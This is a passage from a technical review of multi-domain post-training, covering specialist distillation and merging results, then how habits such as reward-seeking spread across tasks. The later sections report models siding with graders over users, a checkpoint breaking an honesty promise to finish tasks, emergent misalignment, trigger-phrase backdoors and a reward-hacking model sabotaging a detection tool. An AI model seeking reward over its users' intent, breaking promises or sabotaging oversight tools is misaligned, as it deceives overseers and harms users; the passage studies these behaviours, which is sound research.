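Upstage's *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists three specialists for reasoning, five for agents and tools, and four for preferences and alignment, including one that learns when to decline to answer. Upstage kept a stage of mixed RL, mainly on science and mathematics, before training the specialists. It left task rewards out of the distillation stage, although some earlier recipes add them to the loss. Distillation needs only one response per prompt, unlike GRPO, so each update can cover many more prompts. Omitting task rewards also prevents the student from exploiting them, but it removes a signal that might have helped the student surpass its teachers.

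Motif Technologies' *Motif 3* (2026) describes six specialists trained with RL and a seventh, for software engineering, trained by SFT on successful solutions. The RL tasks used 13 kinds of checker. Motif Technologies decided against mixing all the tasks in one RL run because the checkers differed greatly in speed and in how much their rewards varied, and because a failure in one domain could spread to others. The rewards would also have been awkward to combine. For example, declining to answer a hard question earned 0.333, while a Korean chat response that passed every check earned between 0.5 and 1.5, depending on its length.

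Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a student with only two teachers, an agentic teacher for reasoning and agent tasks and an alignment teacher for conversation and safety. Mathematics and coding prompts always go to the agentic teacher, and safety prompts to the alignment teacher. For instruction following and long documents, the software picks one of the two at random for each response.

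Suppose the agentic teacher supervises a prompt with probability $r$ and has probabilities $\pi_A$, while the alignment teacher has probabilities $\pi_B$. At each position, the best compromise for the student is

$$\pi(v) \propto \pi_A(v)^{r}\,\pi_B(v)^{1-r}.$$

If one teacher gives a word 90% probability, the other gives it 50% and $r$ is one half, the student should give it 75%. This figure comes from a form of the product formula for combining policies trained on different rewards. On these prompts, the routing probability weights the two specialists' rewards against each other, so the developer still has to balance them.

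Beam's student scored higher than the better of its listed teachers on 11 of 15 benchmarks. Its largest shortfall was on a coding test, where it scored 40.2 and the agentic teacher scored 43.4. A student can therefore match its teachers overall and sometimes beat them, even without a reward of its own.

### A controlled comparison

In *Open-MOPD*, Gao, Chi and colleagues (2026) tested the method at a scale small enough to rerun the experiment with changes. They fine-tuned SmolLM3, a 3-billion-parameter model, on mathematics, coding and instruction following together. Starting from this model, they trained a specialist in each domain with GRPO, then trained a student with all three specialists as teachers. Every prompt had a correct domain label, so routing errors could not affect the results. The table gives the average score on two benchmarks in each domain.

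| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Instruction following | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | 17.95 | 17.60 | 41.46 | 25.67 |
| Three specialists, each on its own domain | 24.24 | 21.73 | 51.08 | 32.35 |
| Three students, one per specialist | 23.15 | 21.71 | 49.80 | 31.55 |
| Mixed RL | 21.64 | 18.78 | 46.45 | 28.96 |
| Specialists' weights averaged | 19.95 | 19.79 | 43.86 | 27.87 |
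| Specialists' updates added | 22.34 | 22.44 | 46.60 | 30.46 |
| Plain distillation | 21.26 | 19.26 | 43.64 | 28.05 |
| Corrected distillation | 22.42 | 21.73 | 49.58 | 31.24 |

Plain distillation kept 35.6% of the specialists' improvement over the starting model. It did worse than both mixed RL and adding up the specialists' updates. Distilling each specialist into its own student worked well, so most of the shortfall came from combining the three in one student. The gap was largest on instruction following, where the combined student scored 6.16 points below the student trained on that domain alone.

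### How the domains became unbalanced

Gao and colleagues traced the problem to how much each domain contributed to the updates. Their loss averages over tokens, so a domain's share depends on the length of its responses as well as the number of its prompts. Mathematics and coding responses averaged about 10,500 tokens, compared with 409 for instruction following. Instruction following therefore supplied 20.3% of the prompts but only 0.99% of the tokens. Raising its share of tokens to a third through sampling alone would have required about 34 times as many instruction-following prompts.

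Their fix multiplies the loss on each token by the domain's target share divided by its actual share. With a target of one third for each domain, the loss is multiplied by about 33 for instruction-following tokens and about 0.7 for mathematics or coding tokens. This raised the instruction-following score from 43.64 to 47.53 and the mean score from 28.05 to 29.22.

Tasks with equal shares of the tokens can still produce unequal updates, because the signal on each token also depends on how far the student is from the teacher for that task. These gaps started at different sizes and shrank at different speeds. With equal token shares, instruction following at first supplied 48.7% of the total signal, but its share fell to about 9% within 25 steps, while coding's share rose from 39.6% to 63.8%.

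The researchers responded by giving more weight to domains where the model was further behind its teacher, reasoning that the other domains needed less training. This made the shares less equal. Coding received more than half of the weighted tokens on average, and instruction following fell to about 17% late in training. The mean score rose to 29.94, but most of the gain came from instruction following, which had lost weight, while the coding score slipped from 19.57 to 19.31. The instruction-following scores are also noisier, because the researchers sampled one answer per prompt, compared with 64 for mathematics and 10 for coding.

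They had stronger evidence against the opposite rule, which gives more weight to domains with smaller gaps. As the student approached the instruction-following teacher, the weight on instruction following more than tripled. This made the student approach that teacher faster, which raised the weight again, and training collapsed at step 74.

Generating text is slow, so developers often make several updates from one batch of responses. This causes another problem, because the student's probabilities change with each update. In the two-word example, the first update might raise the student's probability of Canberra from 50% to 70%. The correct signal for that word is then $\ln(0.9/0.7) = 0.25$, but a run that stored the student's old probability would still use 0.59. Gao and colleagues recalculated the student's probabilities before every update and reused the teacher's, which added no measurable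 time.

| Method | One update per batch | Four updates per batch |
|---|---|---|
| Plain distillation | 28.05 | 29.28 |
| Equal token shares | 29.22 | not run |
| Equal token shares and gap weights | 29.94 | 30.43 |
| All three repairs | not needed | 31.24 |

With four updates per batch, the three repairs together raised the score by 1.96 points, from 29.28 for plain distillation to 31.24. The paper instead compares 31.24 with 28.05, a gain of 3.19 points. The run that scored 28.05 used smaller batches of responses and made only one update per batch, so outdated probabilities can't have lowered its score.

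The corrected student's lead over the model merged by adding up the updates is smaller still, at 0.78 points. It comes almost entirely from instruction following, and the merged model did better on coding. These results come from one small student model. They give good evidence that unequal response lengths can spoil distillation, but only modest evidence that corrected distillation beats a good merge.

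Reflection AI also averaged Beam's loss over tokens, so the long coding sessions may have supplied most of the training signal. The student still performed about as well as the alignment teacher, perhaps because it started close to both teachers.

### Disagreement between teachers

Teachers from different domains could also push the student in opposite directions. Gao and colleagues had all three teachers score every token the student wrote, including tokens in the other teachers' domains. They measured disagreement as the highest log probability minus the lowest. The difference averaged 0.126, which corresponds to the highest probability being about 13% above the lowest. Only 0.62% of tokens had a difference above 1, meaning the highest probability was at least 2.7 times the lowest. The share was 3.9% for instruction following.

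Removing the 1%, 5% or 20% of tokens with the most disagreement from training lowered the mean score by 0.52, 0.73 and 0.75 points. In a separate run, replacing the assigned teacher with the average of all three wherever the difference was at most 1 lowered the score by 0.83 points. Removing the tokens with the most disagreement may have done harm because some of them are where a specialist's knowledge matters most.

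The researchers conclude that disagreement between teachers is probably not the main obstacle. Their test compares the teachers' probabilities for the same text, but it does not measure gradient conflict, which depends on how training the student on one domain's text changes its behaviour on another's. Three teachers could agree about every word and still produce conflicting gradients in the student's shared parameters.

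### What makes a good teacher

RL specialists were easier to merge than SFT specialists in the experiments by Zhu and colleagues and by Ren and colleagues. In *Train4Merge*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL specialists also make better teachers. They trained SFT and RL teachers from Qwen3.5-9B in three domains: operating a phone, solving geometry problems and locating items on a screen. Where they could, they paired SFT and RL teachers with similar scores, and they started every student from the same original model.

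| Model | Phone tasks | Geometry | Locating items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.7 | 79.7 | 65.2 |
| SFT teachers | 22.8 | 88.5 | 68.2 |
| RL teachers | 23.4 | 84.2 | 67.7 |
| Separate students of SFT teachers | 19.9 | 90.7 | 70.4 |
| Separate students of RL teachers | 24.2 | 91.5 | 71.2 |
| One student of all three SFT teachers | 19.9 | 89.7 | 67.3 |
| One student of all three RL teachers | 23.9 | 86.5 | 69.7 |

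When each teacher trained a separate student, the RL teachers produced better students than the SFT teachers in every domain, even where the SFT teacher itself scored higher. The gap was large only on phone tasks, where the RL teacher's student had 15 more successes in 351 attempts. When one student learned from all three teachers, its mean score was 60.0 with RL teachers and 59.0 with SFT teachers, but it scored 3.2 points higher on geometry with SFT teachers. Huang and colleagues chose each student's best checkpoint using the same benchmarks they reported, so the smaller differences are less certain.

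Combining the domains lowered the RL group's geometry score from 91.5 to 86.5. The joint student may have had too little practice on geometry, or the other domains may have interfered.

The researchers think that RL teachers are easier to match because they stay closer to the student's starting point. The RL teachers had moved only 20% to 37% as far through parameter space as the SFT teachers. For phone tasks, the team also trained a third teacher with SFT followed by RL:

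| Teacher's training | Distance from start | Teacher's score | Student's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.27 | 22.8 | 19.9 |
| SFT, then RL | 1.77 | 23.4 | 21.4 |
| RL | 0.53 | 23.4 | 24.2 |

Of the two teachers that scored 23.4, the closer one produced the better student. We can't conclude that distance itself was the cause, because the comparison covers only three teachers in one domain and their training methods also differed.

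If the explanation is right, developers can also help by moving the student closer to its teachers. In *Open-MOPD* and Motif 3, the student and the RL teachers start from the same SFT model, so an early SFT stage does not separate them. Reflection AI went further and fine-tuned Beam's student on both teachers' SFT data and on responses the finished teachers had generated. It found these responses important for reaching the teachers' level. This fine-tuning alone did not recover both teachers' performance, but distillation closed most of the remaining gap.

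### Labels, mixed requests and cost

Developers still need a domain label for each prompt during distillation, although people can use the finished model without one. Labels are easy to supply when the prompts come from separate datasets for mathematics and coding. Real conversations are harder to sort, and a wrong label means the student learns from a teacher that was never trained on that kind of request.

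Distillation does not resolve ambiguity in a prompt. Suppose "The fall of Rome" goes to a history teacher 60% of the time and a poetry teacher 40% of the time, and the first word of the response determines whether it is prose or verse. If the history teacher chooses prose 99% of the time and the poetry teacher chooses verse 99% of the time, the product formula gives prose a probability of about 71%. The student still has to guess which form the user wants, as it would after mixed RL.

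Requests that span domains, such as the rhyming summary, pose a different problem because no single teacher may have learned the whole task. Reflection AI tested for a related failure it calls split-braining, in which the student behaves like one teacher or the other depending on superficial features of the prompt. It placed hard reasoning problems inside conversational prompts and saw no significant drop in reasoning performance. However, models sometimes ignored small changes to the prompt, such as a request for a different output format, and needed stronger cues to behave like the alignment teacher. Reflection AI reported no scores for this test, and its two teachers offer far fewer combinations than twelve would.

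Using many teachers also takes a lot of memory. At two bytes per parameter, Solar Open 2's twelve teachers take up about 6 terabytes. Upstage keeps one teacher on the graphics processors at a time and the rest in ordinary memory, and groups responses by teacher to reduce swapping. Each response goes to only one teacher, so the computation in a training step doesn't grow with the number of teachers. The teachers' probabilities for all 196,608 tokens in the vocabulary would take up about 26 gigabytes for each small batch. Instead, Upstage sends 4,096 numbers for each position, from which the student's processors can recalculate those probabilities. This is 48 times less data.

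Training the specialists takes more compute than distilling them, and the mixed run in *To Mix or To Merge* needed far fewer GPU hours than training specialists separately. When one team improves its specialist, the developer also has to run more distillation to pass the improvement on to the combined model.

Most of the published evidence comes from developers that release detailed technical reports. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish long documents about their models' abilities and safety testing, but disclose little about how they combine domains in post-training. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the leading closed models learn from separate specialists, mixed RL or both.

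## Habits that spread from one task to others

Developers judge mixed training, merging and distillation mostly by a benchmark score for each task. These scores can miss a form of interference in which a habit rewarded on one task spreads to tasks where it wasn't rewarded. If poetry training teaches a model to use vivid imagery, its summary of the bridge closure may call the river "a sullen grey ribbon". A judge that checks only coverage and accuracy would score that summary as highly as a plain one.

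### Skills, styles and motives

Benchmark scores can reveal when a skill, such as checking a calculation before answering, spreads to other tasks, because the skill changes how many answers are right. For example, reinforcement learning on mathematics raised science scores. The same scores can miss the spread of a style, such as vivid imagery or long sentences, because it may not affect correctness.

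Motives are harder to observe than habits. In this literature, a model's motive is whatever best explains which behaviour it chooses when several are possible, and the word does not imply feelings. *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* uses "motivations" to mean high-level features inside the network that stay the same across environments and sit between the prompt and the features that select each token. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, says that rewarding a behaviour makes the model better at it and makes the motive behind it more likely to govern later choices.

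Suppose the judge scores summaries higher when they end with a recommendation. A model could learn a style, which is to add a recommendation to every summary, or a motive, which is to work out what the judge rewards and supply it. The summaries would look the same either way. If a new judge rewarded something else, a model that had learned the style would keep adding recommendations, while one that had learned the motive would change its behaviour.

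*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls the second pattern reward-seeking. It defines this as the degree to which a model represents its grader (the process that scores its responses) and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. "Belief" here means stored information that affects behaviour. A model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker. In the extreme case described in *Physics of RL*, a model could memorise a good action for every training situation without representing reward at all.

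### How one task's gradient changes habits on another

Let $h_j$ be the probability that the model shows some habit on prompts from task $j$. After a small step of size $\eta$ along the weighted sum of the task gradients, this probability changes by

$$\Delta h_j \approx \eta \sum_k w_k\, \nabla h_j \cdot g_k .$$

Each task contributes one term to the total pressure on a habit, and the habit spreads if the weighted sum is positive. Suppose the poem task contributes +0.5 towards vivid imagery in summaries. If the summary judge ignores imagery, the summary task contributes zero and the habit spreads. If the judge penalises imagery mildly, the summary task might contribute −0.3, and with equal weights the habit still spreads, but more slowly. A habit therefore spreads most easily to tasks whose scorers don't notice it, and it can't be detected from the scores on those tasks.

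### Why varied training may favour general habits

Suppose a model trains for 1,000 steps, split evenly among $N$ tasks, and can earn reward on one of them through either of two habits. One habit, such as remembering which formulas the problems usually need, works only on that task, while the other, such as working out what the scorer rewards, works on every task. Training reinforces the task-specific habit on $1{,}000/N$ steps and the general one on all 1,000.

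Let the model start out 100 times as likely to use the specific habit, and let each reinforcing step multiply a habit's relative odds by $e^{0.01}$, or about 1.01. The odds of the general habit against the specific one then end at

$$\frac{1}{100}\, e^{\,0.01\,(1000 - 1000/N)} .$$

| Tasks | Steps reinforcing the specific habit | Steps reinforcing the general habit | Final odds, general to specific |
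|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 100 |
| 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 1.5 to 1 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 81 to 1 |

The step sizes are invented, and the argument depends on three assumptions. The general habit has to earn reward on all the tasks. Searching for a flaw in the test program wouldn't qualify, because it earns reward on coding problems but not on poems. The habit also has to appear occasionally in the model's outputs, or RL can't reinforce it. Finally, reinforcing the habit on one task has to strengthen it on the others.

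The last assumption fails if the model recognises each task and keeps a separate set of behaviours for it. Let $c$ be the share of a step's effect that carries over to any other task. On each task, the general habit then receives the equivalent of

$$\frac{1000}{N}\,\big(1 + c\,(N-1)\big)$$

steps. With ten tasks and $c = 1$, that is the full 1,000. With $c = 0.5$ it is 550, and the two habits finish about level, at 0.9 to 1. With $c = 0$ it is 100, the same as for the specific habit, which stays 100 times as likely.

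As with the thinking modes, clear labels keep behaviours separate only when a habit that raises reward on one task lowers it on another. Reward-seeking seldom lowers reward during training, since a model that correctly guesses what each scorer rewards does well on every task. Labels can keep vivid imagery out of summaries, but only if the summary judge penalises it.

### A toy model of reward-seeking

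*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a system of equations. Each response either involves reasoning about the reward or relies on habits specific to the task. Let $p$ be the probability of the first kind, $r$ the average reward it earns, and $l$ the average reward from the task-specific habits, so that the overall average is $pr + (1-p)l$. If $p$, $r$ and $l$ are each a number between 0 and 1 controlled by its own log-odds, following the gradient of this average moves the three log-odds at the rates

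$$\alpha_p\, p(1-p)(r-l), \qquad \alpha_r\, p\, r(1-r), \qquad \alpha_l\, (1-p)\, l(1-l).$$

The difference $r-l$ is the skill gap. The coefficients $\alpha$, which the post calls learnabilities, set how fast each quantity responds to training. Each way of responding improves in proportion to how often the model uses it.

Suppose a model reasons about reward 1% of the time, earning 0.8 when it does and 0.5 otherwise, and all the coefficients are 1. The log-odds of reasoning about reward rise at a rate of only 0.003, while those of the task-specific skill rise at 0.25. On a single task, the specific skill will probably improve enough to earn the same reward before the model has switched to reasoning about reward, and then there is no pressure to switch. With 100 identical tasks and full transfer of the tendency between them, the rate for reasoning about reward becomes 0.30. If the specific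 skills don't transfer, their rate stays at 0.25, and the model has a good chance of switching to reasoning about reward before it learns them.

Reward-seeking can also become dominant without an initial skill gap, if the model gets better at it quickly enough. In the post's simulations, this happens when the number of training environments exceeds a threshold. The threshold is higher when reward-seeking is rarer at the start, and each tenfold fall in its starting probability multiplies the number of environments required by about the same factor.

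The pattern held when the environments differed and transfer depended on how similar they were, but only if reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills did.

Either condition could fail in practice. One reader of the post objected that if reasoning about reward works only on top of task-specific skill, training may gain more from improving that skill further than from adding the reasoning. Another suggested that motives tied to a particular context might make the best strategies easier to find. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the strict division of responses into two kinds and the treatment of reward-seeking as a single quantity. It also leaves out penalties for long reasoning, which would discourage thinking about the grader.

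If the selection argument is right, specialist models that each train on one domain should be less likely to learn habits that earn reward in every domain. This protection may be weak, because a domain such as coding can contain thousands of different environments, and a student model that learns from the finished specialists can copy their habits along with their skills.

### Trait Selection Decomposition

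The toy model assumes its dynamics. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a formal framework for measuring the pressures that make traits more or less common during RL. Van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues wrote the paper with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, and tested the framework across several RL pipelines. They aim to replace verbal arguments about why a trait should spread with measurements that others can check. A developer who knew which pressure made a bad trait more common could change that pressure instead of training against each symptom.

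The framework predicts that, for the same amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward. This agrees with the toy model. Developers want varied training because it helps a model with unfamiliar tasks, but it could also encourage this unwanted motive. The most direct test would be to train copies of one model on few and on many environments with equal compute, then measure how strongly each copy responds to what it believes its grader rewards.

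### Measuring whose preferences a model follows

Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, developed a measurement that could be used for such a test. A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike as long as users and grader want the same thing, so they changed what models believed about users and graders. They did not simply state the grader's preference in the prompt, because capable models may treat such a statement as a test. GPT-5.5, for instance, recognised the contrast between user and grader as a test and submitted the code that users preferred.

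Their procedure for a coding habit works as follows:

1. They write two fictional worlds. In one, the grader prefers list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. A language model expands each party's preference into about 4,600 documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. The documents describe what the parties want and never how AI models respond.
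3. They fine-tune one copy of the model under study on each world, using about 20 million tokens per copy.
4. Both copies solve the same coding problems, and the researchers count how often each uses comprehensions.

If the first copy uses comprehensions more often, the model sides with its grader. The researchers report the gap in log-odds, which keeps habits with very high or very low starting rates comparable:

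$$\Delta = \ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the two copies' rates.

The documents needed to describe two parties with opposed preferences. In preliminary runs, they described only one party's preference, and models applied it to the others too. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that EU law favoured Python comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and began using comprehensions. When the documents described opposed preferences, the method correctly identified whom each of three such test models had learned to please on short Python tasks.

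### Longer training and the grader

The researchers then applied the method to checkpoints from an OpenAI o3 training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations and three matters of style, later checkpoints sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. The gap changed comparatively little when the documents set two of the other parties against each other, which makes it unlikely that later checkpoints simply absorbed documents better. The strength of the trend varied across evaluations.

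In a test with higher stakes than the one on quotation marks, the model promised a supervisor to be honest and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. In one version, the grader rewarded task completion while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, the grader rewarded honesty while the leadership wanted the task completed. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

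| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

Before it was given any documents, the late checkpoint broke the promise about 87% of the time. Documents saying that the grader rewards honesty made it honest most of the time. This suggests that its honesty depended on what the grader was said to reward, which makes the result less reassuring. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents pushed the rate of broken promises well below its starting level, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference in rates between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

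Højmark and colleagues also measured versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the unmodified model and 86 in versions that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. The researchers had not trained those versions themselves, so the result is a fairer test of the method.

There is some evidence of reward-seeking in other models. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's monitoring of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity, which found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled RL episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, suppressing the internal representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

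The o3 results show a change over one training run, but they don't isolate the effect of training on a variety of tasks. Later checkpoints had more training of every kind, and the researchers did not compare runs with different numbers of tasks. The measurement also covers only coding environments, where graders are prominent and the training pressure is strong, so a model that responds strongly to its grader there might barely do so when writing a poem.

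The finding also did not appear in another model. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, repeated the procedure on Olmo 3, whose developers published checkpoints from before and after RL with verifiable rewards. RL did not make Olmo side more with its grader. This was a small project from a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study, but it suggests that RL does not automatically produce the o3 trend. Olmo may have had too little RL to develop the habit, or it may not represent its grader clearly enough to act on what the grader rewards.

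If a model seeks reward, adding tasks may not change that. When a model has learned the wrong cue, developers usually add examples in which following the cue and pursuing the intended goal lead to different behaviour. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses the new scorer's preferences will do well on those examples too, so training will not penalise its reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues point out that such a model could also score highly on alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

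### Narrow training that produced broad misbehaviour

Motives can also spread from a single narrow task. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on these questions. Betley and colleagues named the effect emergent misalignment.

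Two variations help to show what had spread. In one, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model learned to write the same kind of code without the broad misbehaviour, so writing flawed code was not enough to cause it, and the apparent intent behind the code seems to have mattered. In the other, the training examples contained insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt. The model then misbehaved on unrelated questions when the phrase was present and almost never when it was absent. A trigger phrase can therefore confine misbehaviour to certain prompts, and a test that omits the phrase will miss it.

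OpenAI found emergent misalignment with other kinds of training data. Researchers there fine-tuned GPT-4o on incorrect advice about car maintenance, then asked it for ten ideas for getting money. Its list began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting, whereas the original model's list began with freelance work, selling valuables and short-term consulting. The researchers also saw the effect when they trained reasoning models with reinforcement learning, so imitation isn't the only cause.

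In those experiments, researchers deliberately rewarded or demonstrated bad answers. A 2025 Anthropic study of reward hacking came closer to ordinary training. The researchers gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on coding tests, then trained it with RL in real coding environments where the cheats worked. As the model cheated more often, it also misbehaved more often in ways that nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the code 12% of the time.

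Ordinary chat training afterwards made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Keeping separate behaviours for separate kinds of task isn't always an improvement, since a developer who tested this model only in conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

The most effective remedy was to tell the model in the training prompt that cheating was acceptable in that environment. The model still learned to cheat, but its broader misbehaviour fell by at least 75%. The researchers call this inoculation prompting. They think the instruction breaks the association between cheating and bad intent, much as the security class did in Betley's experiment. Højmark and colleagues describe it as a partial remedy, because models can still generalise from the training in undesirable ways.

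### Rewarding good behaviour directly

If bad motives can spread from narrow training, good ones might too. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues tested this at OpenAI in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026). They used RL to reward beneficial behaviour in realistic situations, targeting traits such as truthfulness, accepting correction, and being open about how the model reached its answer. When they tested the model outside its training domains, scores rose on more than 80% of over 50 benchmarks, which suggests that training had strengthened something broader than good answers to the training prompts.

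However, the share of benchmarks that improved doesn't measure the size of the improvements, and the results can't show which motive spread. A model could score better on such tests because it had become more truthful or because it had become better at recognising what graders of truthfulness reward. Applying the contrastive measurement before and after training would help separate these explanations.

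OpenAI describes the traits as a starting point for experiments, not as an answer to which values AI should have. It reports that its released models scored substantially better on the traits over time, from o3 in April 2025 to GPT-5.5 Thinking a year later. Those models differ in many other ways, so we can't tell from the trend how much of the improvement came from this training.

OpenAI did not publish its environments or training data, so for *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) built their own version from synthetic scenarios and open models. They trained GPT-OSS-20B with GRPO for 100 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt, updating only a small LoRA adapter. The model improved on the traits in domains left out of training and on separate alignment benchmarks. It was also less likely to behave badly when assigned a hostile persona, which is some evidence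 that the new habits extended beyond friendly prompts.

The same approach had much weaker effects on two other models, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning-30B-A3B and Inkling-2-Small. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their synthetic data was not good enough to improve these models, and that newer models already behave well, which leaves little room for improvement. Both explanations are plausible. Developers could fix the first problem with better data, but the second would mean that the benefit shrinks as models improve.

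### Predicting which habits will spread

Developers could manage this more easily if they could predict which habits training will carry to other tasks. In *Quine can predict cross-propensity spillover*, megasilverfist (2026) reports a test of how well people can do this. A research group fine-tuned models to show more or less of each of 24 tendencies, then measured the change in all 24 after each kind of training, which gives 1,152 combinations. Before seeing the results, outside entrants either predicted a subset of them or wrote a theory that a language model converted into predictions.

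The score was a rank correlation, which is 1 for a perfect ordering of the effects and about 0 for guesses. Noise in the data limited the score to about 0.85. An entry called Quine scored 0.36 when its 672 blank predictions were left out and 0.28 when each blank counted as a prediction of no effect. Under the second rule, a theory based on human psychology came first, with 0.30.

These predictions clearly beat chance but missed most of the pattern, so a developer who adds a task still has to test how the model behaves on the other tasks. The experiment used SFT. Nobody has run a comparable one for RL, where the responses a model happens to try also affect which habits become stronger.
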